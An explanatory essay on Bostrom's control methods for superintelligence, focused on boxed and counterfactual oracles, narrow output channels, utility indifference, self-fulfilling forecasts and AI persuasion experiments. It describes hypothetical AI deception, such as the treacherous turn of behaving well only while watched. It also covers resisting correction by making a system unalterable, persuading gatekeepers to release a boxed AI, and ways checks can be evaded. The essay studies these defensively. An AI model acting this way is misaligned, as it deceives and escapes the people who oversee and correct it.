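# Oracle, genie, sovereign and tool AI: how each design combines limits on action with limits on motivation

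## Two ways to make a system safe and four kinds of system

Oracle, genie, sovereign and tool are four possible designs for a superintelligent machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. No such system existed when he wrote, and the best Go programs still played like strong amateurs. He therefore reasoned from what such a machine could do in principle, and proposed safeguards that nobody had yet tried on anything comparable.

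The worry behind the proposals rests on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A very capable machine could therefore have aims that people would find pointless or appalling. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with quite different final goals will still pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals intact and gathering resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal. If both claims hold, a superintelligence with badly chosen goals could come into conflict with people even if nobody had built hostility into it.

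### The control problem

Chapter 9 of the book treats preventing that conflict as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for the trouble that arises when one party appoints another to act on its behalf. A project to build a superintelligence faces two such problems. The sponsor has to worry that the developers will pursue their own ends, and the usual remedies include background checks on staff, version control and independent auditors. The project also has to worry about the machine, and Bostrom uses the name "control problem" only for this second worry. It becomes acute once the system is running, and ordinary management does not address it.

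Bostrom argues that a long run of good behaviour in a laboratory is not enough to show that a machine that can plan is safe to release. A system that had harmful goals and understood its situation would have good reason to cooperate while it was weak and under observation, so one would expect a clean record from both safe and dangerous systems. He calls the later change in behaviour the treacherous turn. Bad behaviour in testing still shows that something is wrong. But a system that had become powerful enough could resist any later correction, so at least one safeguard other than testing has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent.

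Some readers thought the difficulty overblown. Katja Grace (2014) quotes two of them in *Superintelligence 13*, a post for her online reading group on the book. The science writer Brian Clegg felt that Bostrom had given too little thought to ways of cutting a system's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, called it an engineering problem. When people dislike what a program decides, he argued, they change the program, and he could see no clear advantage to a program in making itself unalterable. Kelly and Bostrom disagree mainly on this last point. If instrumental convergence holds, a system does gain by making itself unalterable, because it will do less for its current goals if somebody rewrites them. Whether a given system would reason that way depends on its design, which is one reason to distinguish between designs.

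### Limiting what a system can do, shaping what it wants

Since testing alone will not do, Bostrom looks for other safeguards and sorts them into two classes. Capability control limits what a system can do or affect, whatever it wants. Motivation selection shapes what it wants, so that it does not try to cause harm. ("Wants" is shorthand for the goals by which a system picks its actions, and implies nothing about feelings.) Capability control has four methods:

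- Boxing confines a system so that it affects the world only through a narrow, chosen output channel, such as a text terminal.
- Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals better than rebellion does.
- Stunting holds down the system's own faculties, for example with slow hardware, a small memory or a meagre supply of information.
- Tripwires run diagnostic tests on the system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down at signs of dangerous activity.

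Motivation selection also has four:

- Direct specification writes the system's goals or rules out explicitly, as Isaac Asimov did for his fictional robots with the three laws of robotics.
- Domesticity gives the system goals of limited scope, so that it wants to affect little.
- Indirect normativity gives the system a procedure for working out what to value, for instance by finding out what people would want from it after long and careful thought.
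- Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human being's, and makes it more intelligent.

Boxing can be applied to almost any machine, including one whose designers never thought about safety. Stunting is harder to get right, because a system with too few restrictions may find a way to make itself smarter, while one with too many is just another piece of weak software. Augmentation helps only builders who start from a brain or an organisation of people, not those programming a machine from scratch.

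Direct specification looks like the simplest of the eight methods but may be among the hardest. John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, considers Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. People come to harm all the time, so a powerful and literal-minded robot might put everyone into an artificial coma. A tighter definition of harm could rule out comas, but Danaher expects further loopholes, as anyone who has studied how ordinary laws are drafted would. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 14*, is less sure that the case is hopeless. To her, such stories seem to show only that a few people have not produced a watertight specification in a little time, and she asks what a thousand researchers might manage in a decade. That is a fair objection to calling the task impossible, but it is less reassuring if,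 as Bostrom supposes, the specification has to be right the first time somebody uses it.

Incentives fit a little awkwardly under capability control, because they work on what a system chooses to do, which sounds like motivation. Bostrom replies in a note that motivation selection, in his sense, covers only methods that shape final goals. The threat of a penalty leaves those goals unchanged but removes a possible outcome, the one in which the system enjoys the gains of defection and escapes punishment. A measure that doesn't change the system's final goals therefore counts as capability control, even when it works by persuasion.

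Bostrom regards capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure at best. Grace gives one reason in *Superintelligence 13*, which is that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly stall a superintelligence, and someone less careful may meanwhile overtake its owners with an unrestricted one. She adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a restricted system could turn out to be nearly as useful as a free one, or useful enough to help its owners reach a safer position. Bostrom also sees a natural fit between a box and a domestic goal, because a system that cannot get out, and would not try to if it could, faces two barriers. He advises building each barrier as though it were the only one, because two flawed barriers can still fail together.

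### Agents and utility functions

Much of the argument about what a system wants uses a piece of decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that the system prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighting each outcome by its probability if the system takes that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

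Here *a* is the action, *w* runs over the possible outcomes, P(w | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(w) is the utility of that outcome. In this literature, an agent is a system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have on the world. The textbook example is a machine that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Real machines can only approximate this calculation, and a system may behave as an agent without having an explicit utility function in its code.

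The formula shows why a modest-sounding goal can still be dangerous. In Bostrom's example, a machine's goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Its utility is 1 if the number is right and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is the probability that the number is right. Suppose the machine has made its million and is 99.9% sure of the count. If it stops, its expected utility stays at 0.999. Counting again raises that figure slightly, and building more computers to look for errors in its own reasoning may raise it further. The machine can never be completely certain, and its utility function doesn't penalize the resources it uses for checking. Setting a target range, such as 999,000 to 1,001,000 paperclips, doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason.

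Bostrom also uses the arithmetic for safety, in an incentive scheme that needs both capability control and motivation selection. The builders give the system the final goal of receiving certain secret number sequences, which serve as reward tokens, and store them where they can quickly destroy them. The first token supplies 99% of all the utility the system can ever get, the second supplies 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that cooperating carries a risk below 1% of losing the next token, and rebelling a risk of at least 2%. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, of the utility still available, even if no token after the next one ever comes. Rebellion is worth at most 0.98, provided that losing the next token means losing all the later ones too. Cooperation is therefore slightly better, though Bostrom points out that the system might doubt whether its operators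 would deliver the tokens. Withholding a token is capability control, but it influences the system only because the builders have already given it the goal of receiving tokens, which is motivation selection.

### Four types of system

Some of the eight methods combine well and others exclude each other, so at the end of chapter 9 Bostrom considers which combinations different types of system would allow. Chapter 10 describes four types, which he calls "castes".

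An oracle is a system whose only outputs are answers to questions. Bostrom's everyday examples are the pocket calculator, a very narrow oracle for arithmetic, and the internet search engine, a partial one for general knowledge.

A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. An industrial robot does this within a small repertoire.

A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue open-ended and possibly long-range objectives. An automated trading system that buys and sells without asking anyone for approval is a limited example.

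A tool AI computes and displays results for a person to use, as a spreadsheet does when it adds up a column. It is not designed to show goal-directed behaviour.

The examples of the robot and the trading system come from a reader's comment under Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014). The same reader classed satellite navigation as a genie and self-driving cars as sovereigns, but both classifications are disputable. A navigation device gives directions but does not drive, so by Bostrom's definition it looks more like an oracle. A car that takes its passenger to an address and then waits for the next one behaves like a genie.

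A system's type also doesn't indicate how powerful it is. Grace remarks that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign, and so would her readers if they were artificial. The types can overlap too. Bostrom describes calculators and search engines as both tools and oracles, while a superintelligent oracle might instead be an agent that can act only by giving answers.

### From one type to four

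The split began as a way to sort methods for controlling one of the types, rather than as a rival way to sort systems. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom considered how to control an oracle. They grouped the methods into capability control, motivational control (later called "motivation selection") and checks and balances, where safety comes more from an arrangement of several parties than from any one machine.

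The book no longer gives checks and balances a separate heading. Bostrom still discusses comparing the answers of several separately built oracles, but now alongside boxing, as another way in which an oracle lends itself to capability control. The book also now describes four types of system. Bostrom says that oracles, genies and sovereigns differ less in what they could eventually achieve than in the safety precautions that go with each, which makes a type look like a name for a set of safety precautions. Grace doubted this, noting in *Superintelligence 15* that the types seem related to approaches to control but not straightforwardly defined by them.

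Does a design's type alone determine whether its safety rests on limits on action or limits on motivation? And if we already know every limit on what a system can do and everything about its goals, does calling it an oracle or a genie add any information? The answers could differ, since a label might be a useful guide to the usual safeguards and still be redundant once we have listed them. This matters in practice because people sometimes give "it only answers questions" as a reason to trust a system, and that could describe its limits, its goals or something else.

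Bostrom himself cautions that the names are anthropomorphic and serve only as labels. Four plainer questions make it possible to describe any design without them:

- What can it output? The answer should cover every route by which the system can affect anything outside itself, whether that is a single yes or no, a page of text or the movements of a robot arm.
- What are its outputs selected for? Some process, in training or in operation, favours one output over the alternatives, and it may favour accuracy, obedience or some state of the world that the output would help to bring about.
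- Over what period? The results that count in the selection may all fall within one question, or they may stretch over years.
- Who decides the next step? After each output either a person or the system settles what happens next, and the person may understand a great deal or very little of what has happened so far.

The question about outputs clearly concerns capability, and the question about selection concerns motivation. The period and the next step are harder to classify in advance.

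## Oracles kept safe by confinement

The simplest argument that an oracle is safe depends on only one of the four questions about a design, the one about outputs. The builders let only answers out of the machine, and they intend that restriction to protect people even if the machine turns out to have bad goals.

Much of the appeal of confinement is that builders don't have to settle their moral disagreements first. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper that sorted methods of controlling an oracle, lists libertarians, communists, Kantians, utilitarians and neo-Nazis among the groups that might build a powerful machine. Each group would want an autonomous machine to have its values, but all of them could accept the same definition of a safe oracle, as a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. The companion paper also compares the two tasks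 by how long a description each would need. A full account of any group's values would be very long, so by this heuristic a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to specify than a safe autonomous system. Nobody has written either description, so the size of the estimated gap deserves little weight, but the direction seems right. Even with a safe oracle, an owner could still use it for selfish or destructive ends.

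### The assumed machine

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom leave the oracle's software mostly unspecified, because nobody knew how a superintelligent system would work. They assume more about its physical setup. The oracle runs on a single set of hardware in one place, and people can shut it down and reset it. It can read its store of background knowledge but not change it.

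These assumptions support each other. A single substrate gives the builders one thing to enclose, which they would not have if the system ran on computers across a network. A reset erases whatever the system has worked out or planned since it started, and resetting after every answer also shortens the period over which it can plan. Without the read-only store, a reset would either erase the knowledge that makes the oracle useful or preserve any notes the system had left for itself.

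The 2012 oracle is closer to a single machine in a guarded room, where a few people type questions and read replies, than to a commercial chatbot that serves millions of people from many data centres. A system confined this way could have any goals, which is why Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that an oracle of this sort is a hostile system in a box.

### Physical limits

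The companion paper describes several physical measures. The box might be a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, containing inert gas or a vacuum. The oracle has no manipulators and as little control as possible over anything with moving parts, so that it cannot start manufacturing things. The builders might bury the installation in a concrete bunker and surround the cage with explosives that a human gatekeeper can set off. The paper recommends simple barriers over sophisticated ones because a plain wall has no software for the oracle to subvert.

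Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom think that every project should use physical confinement and that none should rely on it alone. A good box closes every route from the oracle to the outside world except its answers. This helps because a system with access to a factory would have many other routes, more than its builders could hope to list. But confinement is not enough alone because the builders cannot also close off the answers, which are the reason for having an oracle.

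### Simulated worlds

A more ambitious proposal is to confine the system to a simulated world. It could act freely there without affecting anything outside, while its builders watched its behavior and decided whether to trust it with more. They might also nest one virtual machine inside another, so that a system that escaped the innermost layer would still be in a simulation.

Confinement is difficult because information has to cross the boundary in both directions. A simulation that nobody could observe would be harmless but useless. Once people observe the simulation and act on what they see, the system affects the outside world, so the simulation still has an output channel.

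Information also leaks into an oracle. An oracle that answers questions about our world has to know something about it, and each new question tells it more. One response is to ration what the system learns, which *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks as the least useful of three informational measures, behind resets and layers of simulation. The people rationing the information can't tell how much a question reveals, because that depends on what the oracle can infer from it, and a superintelligence would infer more than its designers could foresee.

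The case for confining an oracle in layers of simulation is stronger when it is a highly technical system that answers highly technical questions, because a request for a mathematical proof, for example, needs to contain very little about the people who want it. For oracles in general, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider naive reliance on a virtual world dangerous in itself, presumably because builders who trusted it would take fewer other precautions.

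### The arithmetic of a narrow channel

If an oracle can affect the outside world only through its answers, its builders can at least limit how much information those answers carry. The companion paper considers an oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". In information theory, a choice among N possible answers carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Each of this oracle's answers therefore carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A series of k answers can form Nᵏ different messages, so twenty three-way answers allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

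| Permitted answers | Choices per answer | Maximum bits per answer | Possible messages in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | About 1 million |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.58 | About 3.5 billion |
| One item from a list of 32 | 32 | 5 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Three digits of a probability | 1,000 | 9.97 | 10⁶⁰ |

Three and a half billion possibilities amount to less than 32 bits, enough to spell out any six-letter string but not every seven-letter one. An oracle limited to so little output would need far longer to talk anyone into anything than one that writes essays. The limit also makes the oracle less useful, which partly cancels the benefit, because people may need to ask more follow-up questions when they don't get a precise figure. A probability given to three digits carries as much information as six three-way answers, but it may save some of those questions.

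Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) formalize the idea as the low-bandwidth oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one of the system's possible outputs would lead to its release, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. The designers therefore limit the system to a list of permitted answers that excludes every such output. One way to do this is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The estimate is the weak point, because it depends on how words affect people and there is no formula for it.

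Short answers can also combine into a longer one that nobody has approved. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would come from an approved list of 32, but nobody would have approved all 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the designers can check the first half, reward it and shut down the first oracle before they consult the second. They also require that a single oracle care only about the reward for its current answer, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. That requirement limits the oracle's motivation, so even this design does not rely on the channel alone for safety.

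### An answer is also an action

The calculation counts the messages an oracle could send but leaves out what people do when they receive one. Suppose the managers of a dam ask whether it will survive the coming flood. If the oracle answers "yes", the people downstream stay at home, and if it answers "no", they leave. Thousands of lives may depend on this one-bit answer. An oracle that suggests a move in a friendly chess game sends more bits but affects almost nothing.

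If the reader takes action A after "yes" and action B after "no", and V is the value of what follows, then the answer makes a difference of V(A) − V(B). That expression doesn't include the number of permitted answers. A narrow channel limits how finely an oracle can steer its readers, but how much each answer changes what they do depends on the question and on how much they trust the reply. An answer that people act on is therefore an action, so even an oracle with very few permitted answers can be an agent.

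An oracle can influence the outcome it predicts without lying. Suppose an oracle names which of two companies' shares, A or B, will rise more over the next week. Without a prediction, A would rise by 5% and B by 3%, but naming either company prompts investors to buy its shares and adds four percentage points to its rise. If the oracle names A, A rises by 9% and B by 3%, and if it names B, B rises by 7% and A by 5%, so either prediction would come true. In one of their examples, Armstrong and O'Rourke score such an oracle by the final ranking of the share it names, and here either answer would earn the maximum score. Something about the system other than accuracy must therefore determine which answer it gives.

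Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where an answer can turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one. Good questions have answers that don't depend on whether anyone hears them. They also accept a weaker condition, which is that the best answer stays the same whether the oracle speaks or keeps silent. Both conditions restrict the people who ask the questions, and they have to judge beforehand how the world would react. (Another approach makes the oracle indifferent to being read, which is a restriction on its goals.)

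Operators can also check the answers, and the companion paper describes a sensible procedure. They ask only questions that people could solve given enough time. After the oracle has replied, they choose answers at random to verify, so that it cannot behave well only when it expects a test. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers all prove correct, the operators can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. That is a good result for routine work, but an oracle that gave one false answer in 10,000 would pass the same test about nine times in ten, and a single false answer about the dam could cause a disaster.

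The paper's other check is to put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate, since any that lie would all have to give the same false answer to avoid detection. This check works badly when the oracles are also restricted to a narrow channel for safety. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two oracles that lie about it will agree.

### How far AI conversation moves people

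All this matters less if people are suspicious of what a machine tells them. For years the best-known evidence on this came from five role-playing games in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who would earn $10 if they kept him in. According to the companion paper, he persuaded three of the five to let him out. Because there were only five games and a human played the AI, the results show only that a gatekeeper's resolve can fail.

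Studies of persuasion by real systems are now much larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either an AI model or a human, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Across the first two experiments, the AI models shifted opinion by an average of 13.9 points more than the control chat did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win cash prizes.

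One part of the study comes close to testing a narrower output channel. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The researchers also ran a version whose replies averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, to match the debaters. These limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or only about 30%, and left it level with debaters who had received extra coaching.

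That is some support for narrowing the channel and a warning about how little a moderate narrowing achieves. It doesn't tell us how an oracle with three permitted answers would fare, because 55 words is still a very wide channel by comparison. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, a message of that length could carry up to 548 bits, as much as 345 three-way answers. (Most of those word sequences would be nonsense, so the true figure is lower, but the gap is enormous.)

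An earlier experiment is closer to an oracle that gives only one written answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. Those differences imply that the fixed message moved opinion by about 7 points, so removing the conversation weakens the influence considerably but leaves much of it.

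Readers were also poor judges of accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The fourth experiment showed that the conversations also affected behaviour, though the stakes were small. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control chat, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

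When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the three opinion experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about lasting changes in political opinion, but less so about an oracle, whose readers may make an irreversible decision within the hour.

The most serious counter-evidence is Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about one percentage point on a question with two possible answers. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey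 experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people to sit through an argument.

An oracle with an agenda would presumably hide it, as Kalla's chatbot did, and in that respect his result is encouraging. But an oracle's users would read its answer closely, on a subject they had raised themselves, and often without a firm view to defend. In those ways they seem more like the people in the open conversations. None of these experiments involved a superintelligence or a decision on the scale Bostrom had in mind, but they make it hard to argue that people are safe from a system merely because it can only send them text.

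### The verdict of the 2012 review

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found their review of control methods discouraging. They judged physical confinement necessary but insufficient, and the other methods inadequate, problematic or in some cases dangerous. They attributed this partly to neglect. Control methods in other fields had developed through long practice or extensive theory, but hardly anyone had worked on methods for controlling oracles, so a modest effort might still bring considerable progress.

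Yet they supported research on oracles. The builders of an oracle have to keep the system in its box and get correct answers out of it. They hold that these problems of containment and accuracy are strictly simpler than the general problem of making a superintelligence safe. Presumably this is because anyone who knew how to build a safe autonomous system could ask it to stay where it was and answer questions accurately, but knowing how to build a safe oracle would not be enough to make a free system safe.

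Accuracy may be a harder problem than it sounds, because a true answer can still omit what the reader most needs to know, such as a side effect of a recommended drug. To decide what to include, the oracle needs some understanding of what people care about, which begins to bring back the moral disagreements it was supposed to avoid. An oracle that answers only "yes" or "no" partly avoids this, but its users then have to think to ask about the side effect.

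The other reason for optimism in *Thinking inside the box* is that a box makes many methods of motivational control work better. Builders who want to give a system a rule against having effects beyond a certain place must first define what counts as the system. According to the companion paper, the definition would need to cover copies of its code, slightly modified copies, and separate programs that together behave as it does. If the system runs on one set of hardware in a sealed room, the builders have a much clearer boundary to write into the rule, and the walls may still contain the system if the rule is worded wrongly.

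## Oracles kept safe by what they want

A box limits what an oracle can reach but doesn't change its goals. The alternative is to give the oracle a goal that it could pursue as hard as it liked without hurting anyone. The obvious candidate is an answer-only goal, which concerns only the quality of the answer and not what happens after the oracle gives it. An oracle with this goal would have no reason to seek its release or gather resources for later. But "quality of the answer" needs a definite meaning, and the natural definitions tend to make the goal depend on the outside world again.

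### What counts as accurate

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom asked for informative accuracy rather than literal truth, because literal truth is too easy to supply. If an engineer asks whether a bridge will carry a lorry, "yes, unless it collapses" is true. A list of every rivet's position and condition would also be true, but nobody could read it in time. A true answer can mislead by omission, as when a drug recommendation leaves out a side effect.

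An informative answer has to leave the reader with a better understanding of what they wanted to know. To score an answer by that definition, someone has to find out what the reader believes afterwards, and an oracle that earns its score by changing beliefs has a reason to learn how to change them.

Forecasts avoid this difficulty. If the answer is a number or a probability, the builders can use a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it really expects. One is −(F − q)², where q is the forecast and F is the outcome. Suppose an oracle thinks that rain is 70% likely, and count rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If it says 0.7, its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If it exaggerates and says 1, its expected squared error rises to 0.30. The score doesn't depend on any reader's opinion, so most of the formal work on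 answer-only goals deals with forecasts.

### Indifference to being read

Builders may also doubt that their system cares only about accuracy. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010) describes a way to remove one incentive from a system without understanding its other goals. Armstrong imagined a person ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. Ordinarily the AI would try to get control of the explosives. Armstrong's method adjusts the AI's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off, which leaves it no reason to spend effort on controlling them.

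In the discussion under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, he suggested using the same method on an oracle. Each answer would pass through a random physical process with a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone saw it. The builders then leave the oracle's utility function u alone in the cases where the answer is erased, and correct it in the cases where people read the answer:

v = u − E[u | a, read] + E[u | a, erased]

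Here *a* is the answer and E[u | …] is the expected utility in the stated circumstances. The first two terms average out to zero over the cases where people read the answer. The oracle therefore values each answer as if it were certain that nobody would read it, which is called calculated indifference.

Suppose an oracle wants more hardware and also places some value on having a correct answer on file. A manipulative falsehood is worth 90 to it if people read it and 0 if they don't. The truth is worth 10 if people read it and 5 if they don't. With a one-in-a-million chance that the answer is erased before anyone reads it, the oracle prefers the falsehood by about 90 to 10. After the correction, it prefers the truth by 5 to 0, however small the chance of erasure. But if the oracle cared only about hardware, both answers would be worth 0 after the correction, so it would have no motive to manipulate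 people and no motive to answer correctly either.

A participant in the same discussion proposed changing the oracle's beliefs instead, so that it was certain nobody would ever read its answers. Armstrong agreed that this would produce the same behaviour, but objected that the oracle would then see something it thought impossible happen every day, and a capable system might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and why. The corrected utility function lets the oracle keep true beliefs.

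The method's correction covers only one event. The AI sitting on explosives may ignore the detonator and still deceive the people who could cut its power, and an oracle that is indifferent to whether its answers are read may still have reason to use any other route out of the box. Armstrong also warned that a system able to rewrite itself might not preserve the correction, though he expected that it usually would.

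### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even an oracle that cares only about accuracy needs this treatment, because a forecast that people act on can alter the thing it forecasts, as with the two companies' shares. Such a forecast is called a performative prediction, and it gives an oracle that wants to be right a motive to influence people.

Suppose a free concert draws 100 people if nobody reads a forecast of its attendance. If the organisers publish a forecast of q people, attendance is 60 + 0.5q, because a bigger expected crowd attracts more people.

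| Published forecast | Attendance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 110 | 115 | 5 |
| 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 140 | 130 | 10 |

An oracle rewarded for being right announces 120, because that is the only forecast that comes true. It has no preference for large crowds, but 20 people are there because of its forecast. The effect doesn't require planning. If the builders retrain the oracle after each concert on the latest attendance figure, its forecasts rise from 100 to 110, 115 and 117.5, and approach 120.

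A self-fulfilling answer can be very far from what would have happened otherwise. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor has already written a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks the recipient to predict the gift, and then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque doesn't affect either result. Few real donors behave like this, according to the post, which also gives a more believable case. An AI predicts that a small company will make no profit, and the owner closes it because he assumes that some disaster lies ahead.

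When the forecast is a probability, an oracle may score even better by announcing an inaccurate one. Suppose the chance that a hall sells out is 0.36 + 0.4p when the published chance is p. The only self-consistent forecast is 60%, with an expected squared error of 0.240. If the oracle says 80% instead, the real chance rises to 68% and the expected squared error falls to 0.232. The forecast is 12 percentage points too high, but the outcome has become easier to predict, which slightly outweighs the penalty for exaggerating.

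In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that every strictly proper scoring rule (one that makes the honest forecast the unique best choice when forecasts have no influence) has situations in which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, it almost never is. In their simulations, errors above 5–10% were common. For questions with two outcomes, a carefully chosen scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the oracle's influence is limited, but they also proved that no scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

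Their bank-run example is more worrying than the concert, because several answers are self-consistent. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to take their money out. The actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so if the AI announces any of these forecasts, the bank's chance of failing matches it. The 60% forecast is unstable, since a slight departure from it sends later forecasts towards 10% or 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, under which the bank will probably survive.

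If the AI may announce any number, the squared-error rule does favour one forecast over the others. On this particular curve, the best score comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes the run 94.6% likely and gives an expected squared error of 0.054. The best reassuring forecast, about 3%, gives an expected squared error of 0.078. A slightly different curve could reverse the order. In either case, the bank's fate depends on a detail of the scoring formula.

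### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed alongside the low-bandwidth oracle, combines the accuracy goal with the random erasure from the indifference method. A random device determines whether a rare event, E, happens. If it does, nobody can read the answer, and an automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. If E doesn't happen, the oracle receives nothing and is switched off before people read its answer.

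Write S(F, q) for the score of forecast q when the outcome is F. Answers that people read contribute zero, so the expected reward is

P(E) × E[S(F, q) | E]

The oracle's choice of q does not affect P(E), so P(E) scales the expected reward for every answer equally and can be ignored. When E occurs, q does not affect F either, because nobody has read it. The oracle therefore faces an ordinary forecasting problem, and with a proper scoring rule its best answer is the average outcome it expects if E occurs. For the concert, that is 100. The oracle gains nothing by announcing 120, since 120 comes true only when people read it, and then there is no reward. For the same reason, it gains nothing by writing a message that would persuade somebody to open the box.

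*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a diagram of which variables affect which. In the diagram, the actual state of the world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the oracle doesn't need a utility function, and that the approach also works for a simple sequence predictor.

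The derivation requires that the oracle be unable to influence P(E), so it must have no way to affect the random device. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "unriggable" if nothing the system does changes its probability, and illustrate the danger with a robot at a concert venue. The robot is meant to give wristbands to adults at the door, and later earns a reward for each drink it sells to somebody wearing one. If it maximises the sum of its rewards, it gives everybody a wristband. A counterfactual oracle with positive scores would likewise have an incentive to get more of its answers erased, since doubling P(E) doubles its expected reward. If its scores were all negative, as with squared-error penalties, it would have an incentive to prevent erasure.

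### The cost of a forecast about another world

If the organisers publish the counterfactual oracle's forecast of 100 and put out 100 chairs, 110 people turn up and ten have to stand. The organisers could have put out 110 chairs if they had known the formula 60 + 0.5q, but that formula describes how the public reacts to the forecast, which was part of what they needed to find out. The size of the error depends on how strongly people respond, and nothing in the design limits it.

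Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this in a small experiment, training a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. With one, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6, and was forecast to earn 6, earned 7.8. The network learned only from cases where its forecast was erased, and its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published forecasts. A network that has learned the erased cases perfectly makes published forecasts that are too low by 30% of the original profit, giving an average squared error of about 19. For the company in the example, a self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5.

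For warnings, this kind of error is often welcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. If an oracle says that a flood will drown a valley when nobody hears the warning, the inhabitants can leave, and no one minds that the forecast was wrong. (That work also describes a variant in which the erasures occur only in the model the system uses for planning, so that nobody has to throw away a real answer.)

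The bank is a harder case. Suppose a run has a 70% chance if nobody reads a forecast. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 70%, and the chance rises to 71.8% once depositors have read it. The oracle did not pick the outcome, and it would have forecast 40% if that had been the true figure. But its forecast still made a shaky bank more likely to fail, because the oracle has no motive to prevent a run, just as it has none to cause one. The design therefore rules out deliberate self-fulfilling forecasts but not accidental ones.

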